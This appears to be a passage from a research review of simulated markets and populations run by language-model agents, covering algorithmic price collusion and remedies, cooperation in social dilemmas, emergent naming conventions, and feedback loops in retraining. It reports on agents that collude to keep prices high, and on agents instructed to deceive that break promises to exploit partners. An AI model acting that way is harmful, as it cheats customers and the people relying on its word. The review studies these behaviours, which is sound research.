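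The model never learned the price war that would have stopped the cheater because it rarely tried one, only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 replies per run. When Tran and Yu forced a price war in one reply out of ten, the model learned to use it in every run, though mostly only in the situations where they had forced it. Q-learners try every price, and 49 of 50 found the price war, but they needed about thirty times as much experience as the model. The actions a learner readily tries can therefore determine where it settles, much as the supply of mutations can in a population.

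### Markets with different models

Competing firms may buy their software from different developers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated four-firm markets using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning set to a minimum. Each combination of models ran 20 times for 200 periods. With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

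When all four firms used the same model, the average profit gain was 79 per cent for Claude, 72 per cent for Gemini, 24 per cent for DeepSeek and −15 per cent for GPT. The GPT firms did not earn little because they competed. Their prices drifted to an average of 2.62, so high that many customers bought nothing. Mixing the models had varied effects:

| Market | Profit gain | Average of the single-model markets |
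|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 76% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 48% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 52% |
| One of each | 2% | 40% |

Lee attributes the pattern to Gemini, which opens and settles at the highest prices. The mixing effects are uncertain, because none remains statistically significant after correction for the number of mixed markets tested. The difference in stability is clearer. Markets without GPT settled in at least 14 of 20 runs, while those with GPT settled in at most 5. Within mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept prices up, and its rivals profited by charging slightly less.

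Many of these markets settled because the models stopped responding. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini and Claude cut their own prices only about one time in five. In four runs, all four Gemini firms kept their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, they called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. By the demand formula, a firm that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 16 times as much that period. The cut would have left it better off even if the others had then moved to the competitive price for good, so the firms were not in equilibrium.

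### A person among the algorithms

Some sellers may continue to set prices by hand. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) proves how this can affect a high price that is locked in. In the model, N sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make, at prices between 0 and 1, and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. The sellers' pricing programs start at an equilibrium of the repeated game, where threats can hold the price at 1. Then one seller turns its program off and sets prices by a no-regret strategy, which in the long run does at least as well as any fixed price would have done.

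A short calculation shows why the market price falls. Let c be what this seller earns per round after the change. Charging a fixed price p would have earned p in every round in which all the rivals charged more than p. Without regret, that total can't average more than c, so the rivals' lowest price exceeds p in at most a share c/p of rounds. Adding this up over all prices limits the average market price to

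c + ∫ (c/p) dp, from p = c to 1, = c(1 + ln(1/c))

If the sellers share the profit equally, each earns at most 1/N. No seller can gain by leaving an equilibrium, so c is also at most 1/N, and the market price is at most (1 + ln N)/N. This is 0.33 for ten sellers and 0.06 for a hundred, but 0.85 for two, so the theorem puts only a weak limit on the price in two-firm markets, like those in most of the simulations above.

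Collina and colleagues prove the same rate of decline for any seller who earned no more than the median profit. Such a seller doesn't gain by leaving the equilibrium but can still break it by doing so. If the seller with the highest profit leaves, prices can stay high, because the other programs may have been keeping each other's prices high while letting that seller undercut them. When M sellers use no-regret strategies, the limit is M/e^(M−1) whatever the other sellers do, or 0.74 for two such sellers and 0.09 for five.

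The single-seller result also assumes that the programs keep the strategies they had before the person took over. If they can recognise the change and settle on a new equilibrium, the price can stay close to 1 in a market of any size. They no longer have to make leaving unprofitable, so they can let the person undercut them slightly and keep charging high prices themselves.

Regulators could also set a standard that pricing programs have no swap regret, which is stricter than ordinary no-regret. A seller's strategy meets this standard if the seller would not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with some other price. If every seller's strategy meets it, prices become competitive. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that a rival can manipulate ordinary no-regret learners for extra profit, but can't gain this way from learners with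 no swap regret.

### Warnings, fines and new competitors

Garra tested three remedies on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 models, with seven runs for each combination of remedy and instruction. Under the instruction that favoured high prices, the average price without any remedy was 57 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 24 per cent. The warning reached both firms at once and changed no payoffs, so it may have interrupted a fixed habit of setting high prices, or the firms may have moved together from one equilibrium to another.

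Deducting expected damages from the firms' profits reduced the figure to 8 per cent. The damages grew with the size and duration of the overcharge, and the models received only the reduced profits, not the formula. Adding a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level pushed prices below the new competitive benchmark. This seller both took customers from the firms and disrupted their coordination, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

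Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared a written ban on collusion with enforceable public rules. In their simulated markets, two firms run by language models chose how much of two goods to produce. Language models in such markets often divide the trade, so that each firm dominates one good. Under the public rules, software imposed warnings, then fines, then suspension when market data showed signs of collusion, and firms had ways to return to good standing. Over 90 runs for each condition, severe collusion fell from 50 per cent of runs without rules to 5.6 per cent with them. The ban alone, which appeared only in the models' instructions, made no reliable difference.

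A fine deters a purely self-interested firm only if the fine times the chance of receiving it is at least as large as the profit from colluding. If colluding brings a profit of 10 and the chance of a fine is one in four, the fine must be at least 40. Such fines can work against a lock-in because they change the payoffs that sustain it. They can also work after learning stops, provided the firms still respond to their profits. However, the enforcement software and the main measure of success were both designed to detect divided markets, so the reported fall doesn't by itself show that customers paid less.

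## Experiments with populations of language models

A population of language models can evolve without retraining. The models act on written instructions, so experimenters can copy the instructions of agents that earn more and drop those of agents that earn less. Other experiments involve no copying, and the agents adapt to each other only through what they see or remember.

Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran an early experiment of the first kind in 2024. Their agents played a donor game, in which a player can give up resources so that another player receives a larger amount. The higher-earning half of each generation survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after taking advice from the survivors. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), cooperation rose over ten generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did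 not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. The cooperative strategies may have spread because they earned more, but Vallinder and Hughes noted that their design could not rule out that a model tends to write more cooperative strategies whenever it revises old ones.

### Large groups of strangers

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 people whose AI assistants played against each other. Each person chose a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be selfish or collective. The models described strategies in words in advance and turned them into short programs, which played the games in their place. Willis and colleagues collected 512 programs for every combination of model, attitude and game. Each program received the number of others who cooperated in earlier rounds,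 but not which ones.

The programs played three social dilemmas, each for 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, each player either keeps 1 or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players.
- In the collective risk game, each player again keeps 1 or contributes it, and everyone receives 2 if at least half of them contribute.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows. If all of them show restraint, they take half the stock and it recovers fully. If all of them take twice as much, nothing is left to regrow.

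After four games, each user compares earnings with another user picked at random and may copy that user's model and attitude. The copier gets a different program of the same kind, because people can see which assistant someone else uses but not its code. The chance of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the other user's earnings minus the user's own, with earnings scaled from 0 to 1. This chance is 50 per cent when earnings are equal and at most 73 per cent, so selection is fairly weak.

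The table shows averages over 100 runs after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0 per cent at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100 per cent at the highest.

| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

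Selfish users took over in all three games when the groups had 64 members. Groups of four kept many more collective users in the public goods and common pool games, but not in the collective risk game. The welfare of 23 per cent in the collective risk game is about what 64 players would get if none ever contributed.

Part of the effect of group size comes from the payoffs. A player who contributes 1 to the public good gets 0.50 of it back in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Likewise, a single greedy harvester lowers the next round's stock by 16 per cent in a group of four and by less than 1 per cent in a group of 64. Selfish players in large groups therefore bear much less of the damage they do.

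Another reason, Willis and colleagues suggest, is that some small groups happen to consist entirely of collective users and earn so much that others copy them. If this were the main reason, its effect should have shrunk when users played more games between comparisons, because lucky and unlucky groups would average out. But raising the number of games from four to 16 hardly changed the results. Changing the strength of selection altered the shares more, though large groups still did worse.

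In a single round of the collective risk game, universal defection is a lock-in. A lone contributor loses 1, and in a group of 64, 32 players must contribute together before anyone benefits. Each of the 32 would then get 2 instead of 1. By contrast, a single round of the public goods game, like the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, has no better equilibrium.

The labels "selfish" and "collective" refer to the instructions rather than the behaviour. In the common pool game with groups of four, 41 per cent of users ended up with a selfish Gemini, almost as many as had a collective one. Welfare was still 91 per cent, because Gemini's selfish programs do little damage to the stock in small groups. In groups of 64, a selfish GPT was the most common choice in both the public goods game (65 per cent of users) and the collective risk game (80 per cent).

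### Pairs that keep meeting

The same GPT model did much better in a May 2026 study where two players met repeatedly. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and 1,000 rounds per match. In a population of 12 agents, those with higher payoffs were then more likely to be copied, and each copy replaced a random agent. This continued until all the agents had the same attitude.

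If payoffs made no difference, a population that started with four agents of each type would become entirely aggressive in a third of runs. With the plainest prompt, this happened in 14 per cent of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2 per cent for each of GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned 1.08 per round against its cooperative ones, which stopped cooperating when a partner exploited them. Two cooperative strategies playing each other earned 3.00 each per round.

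Aggressive agents did better when they started in the majority. With eight aggressive agents out of 12, between 12 and 65 per cent of runs ended with only aggressive agents, depending on the model and the prompt. Chance alone would give 67 per cent. When the simulation also reversed one move in ten at random, the range was 52 to 77 per cent, probably because strategies that retaliate also punish accidents.

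Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company behind a model is the strongest correlate of where the population ends up, but the figures support a weaker conclusion. Google's two models differed considerably, and the prompt could matter as much as the company. When Claude first criticised and revised its own strategies, the share of populations that ended up entirely aggressive rose from 2 to 23 per cent with equal starting numbers, and from 12 to 59 per cent with an aggressive majority. Each company's model also wrote the code for its own strategies, so differences in programming could look like differences in attitude.

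*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), a follow-up, removed the programming problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini write all the code. It compared models from four Chinese companies and still found differences, with all-aggressive endings ranging from 1 per cent for Qwen3-Max to 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The strategies themselves must therefore differ. But the study tested only one model from each company, so it can't show whether other models from the same company would behave alike.

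### Mediators and contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra rules could make cooperation advantageous. They told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In a single round with no extra rules, the newer models nearly always defected. The researchers then tried four additions: playing repeatedly with the same partner, playing with changing partners whose records are visible, letting a mediator choose a player's move, and signing contracts.

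In this study's prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If a contract requires a defector to transfer 2 to a partner who cooperated, a cooperator gets 2 and a defector gets 1 whatever the partner does, so cooperation is always better.

A mediator can work without payments. Suppose it announces that it will cooperate for both players if both hand over their decision, and will defect for a player who hands it over alone. Handing over the decision then never leaves a player worse off than choosing personally. Each player gets 2 if both do it, and the mediator's defection protects a player who does it alone from exploitation. In the experiment, the models had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them.

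Tewolde and colleagues measured average payoffs on a scale from 0 per cent, the payoff when everyone defects, to 100 per cent, the payoff when everyone cooperates. They then used the replicator equation to work out which of the six models would spread if all began with equal shares of the population.

| | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No extra rules | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with one partner | 59% | 99% |
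| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without extra rules, there was little cooperation, and selection reduced it further. With three of the arrangements, selection raised cooperation to nearly 100 per cent, partly by removing models that played badly, such as GPT-4o, which sometimes chose a move at random even after working out which was best.

Visible records raised payoffs much less, to only 32 per cent before selection. Payoffs were 23 per cent when agents could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved. The models even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Tewolde and colleagues did not apply selection to this arrangement because, with partners changing, they could not calculate a payoff table for each pair of models.

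The results near 100 per cent depend on which agents were available. The replicator equation can change the shares of the six models but can't add a seventh that evades a contract. Agents can also ignore each other's past moves, refuse the mediator or reject the contract, so universal defection remains an equilibrium under every arrangement. If every agent defected at the start, the population might never begin to cooperate.

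### Group size, partners and starting mix

Differences in experimental conditions partly explain why these results appear to conflict. Selection favoured defection in one-shot games and in large anonymous groups, and mostly favoured cooperation when agents could respond to a particular partner or bind each other with rules.

Being able to single out a partner matters because it lets an agent retaliate against only the defector. An agent in a pair can do this by no longer cooperating, but in an anonymous group of 64 that would hurt all 63 others. Most of them may have been cooperating, and they may respond by defecting too.

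Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) found this difference using a single model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, they told agents to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive and let them message each other. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, deceivers broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, and partners stopped trusting them. When the researchers applied the replicator equation to the average payoffs, the deceivers died out.

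In a four-player game, the agents shared apple trees that stopped bearing fruit unless enough players gave up their harvest to clean away pollution. A single deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 7.13 per round, while each of the others earned 1.38. Without messages the gap was much smaller, 3.76 against 2.14. The deceiver often promised to clean and then harvested, and the others could not keep it from sharing the benefits of their cleaning. Messages made deception more profitable in this game, although they helped to eliminate deceivers where agents could withhold cooperation from them.

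The pair experiment also shows that the more cooperative-sounding type can win without making the population better off. In the published payoff table, benevolent agents earn slightly more than neutral ones against every type of opponent, so they take over. But an all-benevolent population earns 1.90 per round, while an all-neutral one would earn 2.33.

The starting mix of agents can also affect which type takes over. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), agents submitted programs that could read the opponent's program before playing. Some agents were instructed to cooperate honestly, some to deceive, and some to maximise their payoff. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators and a population of deceivers were both stable, and the starting shares determined which one emerged. In a game where agents collected coins on a grid,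 the payoff maximisers took over whenever the starting population was mixed.

None of these experiments varies group size while letting agents target individual partners, so they don't show whether cooperation would survive in a group of 64 whose members could, for example, exclude a known defector.

### A market with fixed payoffs

Pilgrim and colleagues built a market that is a useful comparison because, unlike in all the experiments above, an agent's earnings do not depend on what other agents do. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same arithmetic question each round, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The copies differed only in their system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each task.

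Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, errors were free, but agents paid 1 for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Agents that ran out of money left the market. To replace each one, the model wrote a new version of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, picked at random. The agents did not know the rules and received no feedback, so they could not plan around the rules.

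An agent broke even in the accuracy market if it answered 80 per cent of questions correctly, and in the token market if it used 100 tokens per answer. At the start, agents were right 37 per cent of the time and used about 310 tokens per answer. An average agent in either market therefore lost a little over 200 per round and would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37 to 94 per cent in the accuracy market and fallen from 37 to 10 per cent in the token market. Average token use in the token market had fallen from 309 to 160, so agents there were still losing about 60 per round and probably had not finished adapting. Successful prompts there included "You are a silent calculator" and instructions not to show working.

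Although the token market never rewarded wrong answers, accuracy fell because the model makes more mistakes when it writes out less of its working. Across all the agents, the correlation between tokens used and accuracy was 0.82, and it was almost as strong within each condition.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral control, because a model that rewrites prompts may change them in a particular direction even without selection. The control had no money. Each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and the model created their replacements by rewriting the prompts of other randomly chosen agents. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, but with only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant.

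If that rise is real, about half of the improvement in the accuracy market could have come from rewriting alone. Final accuracy was still significantly higher than in the control, so selection probably accounts for the rest. The token market provides stronger evidence of selection, because accuracy fell there even though rewriting, if anything, tended to raise it. Vallinder and Hughes did not include a control for rewriting.

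Each prompt's payoff was independent of the others, so someone could have predicted which way each market would move by testing a few prompts individually. This wouldn't work in the public goods game, where the same program may earn a lot in one group and little in another. The failure in the token market is also easier to correct than a lock-in, because a large enough fine for wrong answers would immediately make accurate prompts more profitable, whatever the other agents were doing.

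### How a shared name emerges

In a naming game, two agents each choose a name from the same list. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they differ. Any name works equally well, so each one is a possible equilibrium for the population. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran this game with groups of 24 agents, who were paired at random and chose from a list of ten letters. Each agent remembered its last five meetings and did not know that it belonged to a group.

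All four models tested reached a shared name, three of them within 15 rounds. The names were letters, and at first two agents rarely chose the same one. In a version with two names, an agent that matched on its first try repeated the name 99.4 per cent of the time, and an agent that failed switched 97.3 per cent of the time. A name that gets slightly ahead therefore produces more matches, keeps more of its users and attracts others. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing among 26 letters also reached agreement.

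Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that had no significant preference on their first move. The preference appeared once agents had different memories. In one example, an agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. This difference gives M an advantage that grows as the game continues, but testing a single agent at the start would not reveal it.

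Some critics argue that such results can't be told apart from data leakage, in which a model repeats what it read in training about earlier experiments. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that a model may well have read that groups in naming games reach agreement, but that this would not easily explain why different models favour different letters.

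*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that the game rewards matching, and such payoffs are already known to produce conventions. It is therefore not surprising that a shared name emerges. The experiments are more informative about which name wins and how hard it is to replace.

### Committed minorities

Once everyone uses the same name, the group keeps it indefinitely. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this lock-in by adding agents that always used the other name. A small minority of these agents left the group divided, with most agents keeping the old name. A minority above a critical size converted everyone else.

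A simplified model shows why the critical size can be well below half. Suppose each ordinary agent uses whichever name most of its last five partners used. Let c be the share of committed agents, and x the share of all choices that go to the new name. An ordinary agent chooses the new name if at least three of its last five partners did, which has probability

P(x) = 10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵

The population therefore settles where x = c + (1 − c)P(x). If 15 per cent of agents are committed, the new name levels off at about 20 per cent of choices. If more than roughly 16.5 per cent are committed, the only solution is x = 1, and everyone switches. This happens because some ordinary agents meet several committed ones in a row, switch to the new name, and then help to convert others. Longer memories make this less likely. If agents remember nine partners, the committed minority must exceed about 22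 per cent for everyone to switch. Committed agents are more effective than the random mistakes behind stochastic stability because they never change back.

Damon Centola, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Andrea Baronchelli ran a similar test with people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). Flint Ashery and colleagues report that such controlled experiments support a threshold of about 25 per cent. Theoretical models give 10 to 40 per cent. Studies outside the laboratory vary even more, from 30–40 per cent for gender conventions in company leadership to as little as 0.3 per cent for some changes in language and social behaviour.

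The language models had no single threshold either. Replacing a name took a larger minority when the group had been likely to choose that name in the first place than when it had been unlikely to. Because the number of agents needed to change a convention among AI systems depends on the model and on the two conventions involved, the human figure of 25 per cent is not a safe estimate.

### Larger groups

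In a small group, early luck can decide which name wins. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that luck matters less as the group grows. They used pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", instead of letters. Running thousands of live models would have cost too much, so they measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible memory, and simulated agents with those probabilities. The simulations closely matched experiments on live models.

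For each pair of words, one word won more often as the number of agents increased. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63 to 100 per cent. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

The reason is that every simulation starts with empty memories. In a large group, chance differences between individual choices nearly cancel out, so each run follows almost the same path into the same basin of attraction. The winner therefore depends on the model's probabilities, and someone who had measured them could predict it. The group may still be locked in afterwards, but not because of a historical accident like the one in Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies, where the winner depended on the order in which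 the first few buyers arrived.

However, the prediction can't rely on a single agent's first choice, because interaction sometimes strengthened an initial preference, sometimes created one and sometimes reversed it. When the choice was between "her" and "his", agents built on four different models started with nearly the same preferences, but groups built on two of the models settled on "her" and groups built on the other two settled on "his". *In Search of Machine Normativity* argues that a word that wins every time is not a norm, because a norm could have turned out differently.

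A 2026 study by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite, since larger groups had more trouble agreeing. Öz (2026) explains in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that each agent began with one of two arbitrary options. One at a time, agents saw all the others' choices and chose again. They had no memory and earned nothing for agreeing, but most models still tended to follow the majority.

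The strength of that tendency determined how large a group could reach agreement. The limit was around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of 1,000 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed, and De Marzo and colleagues tested no larger groups. Above the limit, agreement becomes exponentially unlikely because agents depart from the majority too often.

Agents reach agreement for different reasons in the two studies. Those in the naming game gain by matching and remember their recent results, while those in De Marzo's experiment have no payoff, so their agreement can't be a Nash equilibrium and no agent would lose by leaving it. A group could therefore settle on a harmful choice through conformity alone, even though no agent had an incentive to make it.

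Later work on larger groups still relies mainly on simulated agents. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses the probabilities from Flint and colleagues to study networked groups, because live models would again cost too much. These probabilities describe isolated choices between two words by agents with short memories. They provide little evidence about how agents would behave if they could discuss a convention, propose a change or agree on a date for switching.

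### Unchanged weights and measured payoffs

Apart from the pricing model that Tran and Yu trained, nearly all the language models in these populations kept the same weights throughout, so selection could only act on behaviours that the models already produced under different instructions. In the token market, for example, no prompt could easily make Claude both brief and accurate at long multiplication. Training might have made it both by improving its arithmetic, which might have kept accuracy from collapsing.

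Retraining a model can also change every agent that runs on it, whereas a copied prompt affects only one agent. A developer could therefore use a single update to move a whole population out of a locked-in convention, without first building up a committed minority, or could accidentally disrupt a useful convention. None of these experiments tests either possibility.

Tewolde and colleagues, Tirapongprasert and colleagues, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner let agents play each other, then used the resulting payoff tables to forecast how each type's share would change under selection. These forecasts assume that each type would keep behaving the same way when its opponents became more or less common, and that describing the game differently would not change the payoffs.

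*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. The researchers had five models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and multiplied all the payoffs by a single factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. As in Tran and Yu's test of pricing agents, this changes only the units, so in theory it shouldn't affect how the models play.

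The models' behaviour changed substantially with the units of the payoffs, often in opposite directions. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more after being told that they were selfish than after being told that they were cooperative. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini instead cooperated more after being told that they were cooperative. The effect of the units also varied with the language of the prompt. A population's predicted equilibrium may therefore depend on whether the experimenter states the payoffs in cents or in dollars.

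## Models trained on data that other models have changed

Outside these experiments, developers keep training new models on text, sales records and user ratings, much of which earlier models have influenced.

### Routes into another model's training

The broadest route is the web, where people now publish text from many different models and developers collect text to train language models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes a strong possibility that future models will learn from other models' output. Outsiders can't easily check whether recent models have done so, because their developers no longer disclose the training data.

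Developers also use such material deliberately. In distillation, a small student model learns from the output of a larger teacher. Synthetic data is the broader term for any material that a model produces for training. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes it as increasingly important in post-training, when developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from general text. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) point out in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* that a student can also influence its teacher, because the student's output may end up on the web and enter the teacher's next training set.

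A model can also shape another's training without supplying any text. Developers often use one model as a judge to score another's answers, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge gives long answers higher marks, every model it grades will tend towards long answers. Agents could also come to influence which of their peers' behaviours are rewarded in training, and so change what those peers learn, though this is a conjecture.

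Users also carry influence from one model to another. Someone who has worked with an assistant for a year may phrase things differently, or hold different opinions, even when writing without it. Another developer may then collect that writing as human data, and no filter for machine-written text would catch it.

Programs may also learn by trial and reward in the same environment, as the pricing programs did and as programs do by design in self-play. They needn't learn at the same time. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives the example of a trading program that moves the prices that later strategies train on.

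### Predictions that change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of models that change the data they are next fitted to. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the resulting loans, the new model changes the next loans, and so on. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it best fits the data that its own use produces, so that retraining returns the same model.

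A stable model may not be the most accurate one. In an example from the same paper, with numbers filled in, half of a set of coins are marked plus and half are marked minus. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ for a plus coin and 0.5 − θ for a minus coin. The predictions affect how the coins land, so plus coins land heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ and minus coins with probability 0.3 − 0.2θ.

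Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.24, and approaches 0.25. At 0.25, the model predicts that 75 per cent of plus coins will land heads, and 75 per cent do. At θ = 1/3, it would predict 83 per cent and only 77 per cent would land heads. Its average squared error would still be lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because the more extreme prediction makes the coins more lopsided and so easier to predict. Retraining does not reach this model because each round treats the current data as fixed.

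### Two models and one outcome

Suppose a music service promotes the songs that it expects to do well. A song's weekly plays, in thousands, then average 1 plus 0.6 times the service's prediction. If the first prediction is 0, retraining gives 1, then 1.6, 1.96 and 2.18, and settles at

1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5

The 1 in the numerator is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, which Hardt (2026) calls the stable signal in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. The remaining 1.5 comes from the service's own promotion.

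If a second service promotes the song just as strongly, plays average 1 + 0.6a + 0.6b, where a and b are the two services' predictions. Both services fit their models to total plays and retrain at the same time. Starting from 0, their predictions go to 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and keep growing. The combined feedback is 1.2, so the formula gives 1/(1 − 1.2) = −5. If both services predicted −5, they would stay there, but from any other starting point, each round takes them 20 per cent further away. Real promotion would stop adding plays at some point, so growth would level off, but the formula no longer gives the level it would reach.

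Testing the services separately would not reveal the problem, because each model is stable as long as the other stays fixed. If the second service keeps predicting 0, the first settles at 2.5. If the first then stays at 2.5 while the second retrains, the second settles at 6.25. If the second then stays at 6.25 while the first retrains, the first settles at 11.9.

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, studied this problem for any number of firms, such as map services whose forecasts jointly affect traffic. They proved that if a measure of the combined feedback is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable equilibrium, where each model is the best fit to the data that all the models together produce. This is usually not a Nash equilibrium of the firms' game, because a firm might reduce its error by deliberately choosing a model that fits the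 current data worse but makes the resulting data easier to predict.

Mahrous and Di Pietro refined the condition by putting the strength of each model's effect on each other model into a matrix and calculating its spectral radius, roughly the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks per round as it passes through the network. Retraining converges if the spectral radius is below 1. For the two music services it is 1.2. If ten services form a ring and each affects only the next one, with strength 0.6, the spectral radius is 0.6, so retraining converges. The measure used by Narang and colleagues is about 1.9 for the same ring, which is too high to guarantee convergence.

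A spectral radius above 1 does not prove that the models will diverge, because the matrix leaves out the direction of each effect. If listeners avoided whatever the second service promoted, plays would average 1 + 0.6a − 0.6b. The matrix would be the same, but both services would reach 1 within two rounds. The strengths of the effects are also hard to measure, because that requires knowing how one firm's model would have turned out if another firm had deployed something different. Both firms may also be reacting to the same news.

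### Overshooting and running away

A prediction can also push the outcome in the opposite direction, as when drivers avoid a road because it is forecast to be busy. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied this case for learners that adjust their models in small steps instead of refitting them completely. The system has only one stable point, which minimises a fixed function, much as in a potential game, and the learners reach it if their steps are small enough. But for any fixed step size, the process can become chaotic if the learners' combined influence on the outcome is large enough. Adding learners can therefore destabilise a system even if none of them changes how it learns.

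This happens because the models overshoot. If the outcome averages 1 − 0.6a − 0.6b and both models refit completely, their predictions go from 0 to 1, −0.2, 1.24 and −0.49, in widening swings. If each model moves only halfway to its new best fit, the predictions go to 0.5, 0.45 and 0.455, and settle. Smaller steps would slow the music services' predictions but not make them settle, because those predictions move steadily in one direction.

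Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can stabilise retraining however strong the feedback is. Suppose each music service penalises large predictions enough to divide its best fit by 1.5. Both services' predictions then settle at 3.33, while plays average 5. The predictions are a third too low, but a song with twice the appeal gets twice the prediction, so the ranking is right. Hardt concludes that even if clicks depend 90 per cent on a platform's ranking and 10 per cent on quality, retraining eventually ranks by quality.

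That conclusion holds only if the feedback is equally strong for every item. Suppose a second song has an appeal of 1.5 instead of 1, but the services promote it half as strongly as the first, for a combined feedback of 0.6. By Hardt's formula, the services predict 1.5/(1.5 − 0.6) = 1.67 for the second song and still predict 3.33 for the first, so the less appealing song ranks higher.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show that the mixture of all the models a no-regret learner has deployed becomes stable, meaning that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. The result requires no assumption about how people respond to the predictions, and it extends to several learners. In an earlier example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. A learner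 that retrains on the latest data alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever, whereas one that fits all its past data stays near one half.

Such stability is weak evidence of accuracy. If the two music services could predict at most 10,000 plays a week, both would end up predicting 10,000 while plays averaged 13,000. No permitted prediction would fit those data better, so the pair would be stable even though both predictions were 3,000 plays a week too low.

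### Model collapse

Training a language model on its own text is a special case of the same loop, in which the predicted outcome is the next word. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published experiments in which they trained each generation of a model on text from the previous one. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their findings that rare events in the original data vanished and the models' behaviour narrowed. Researchers call this model collapse.

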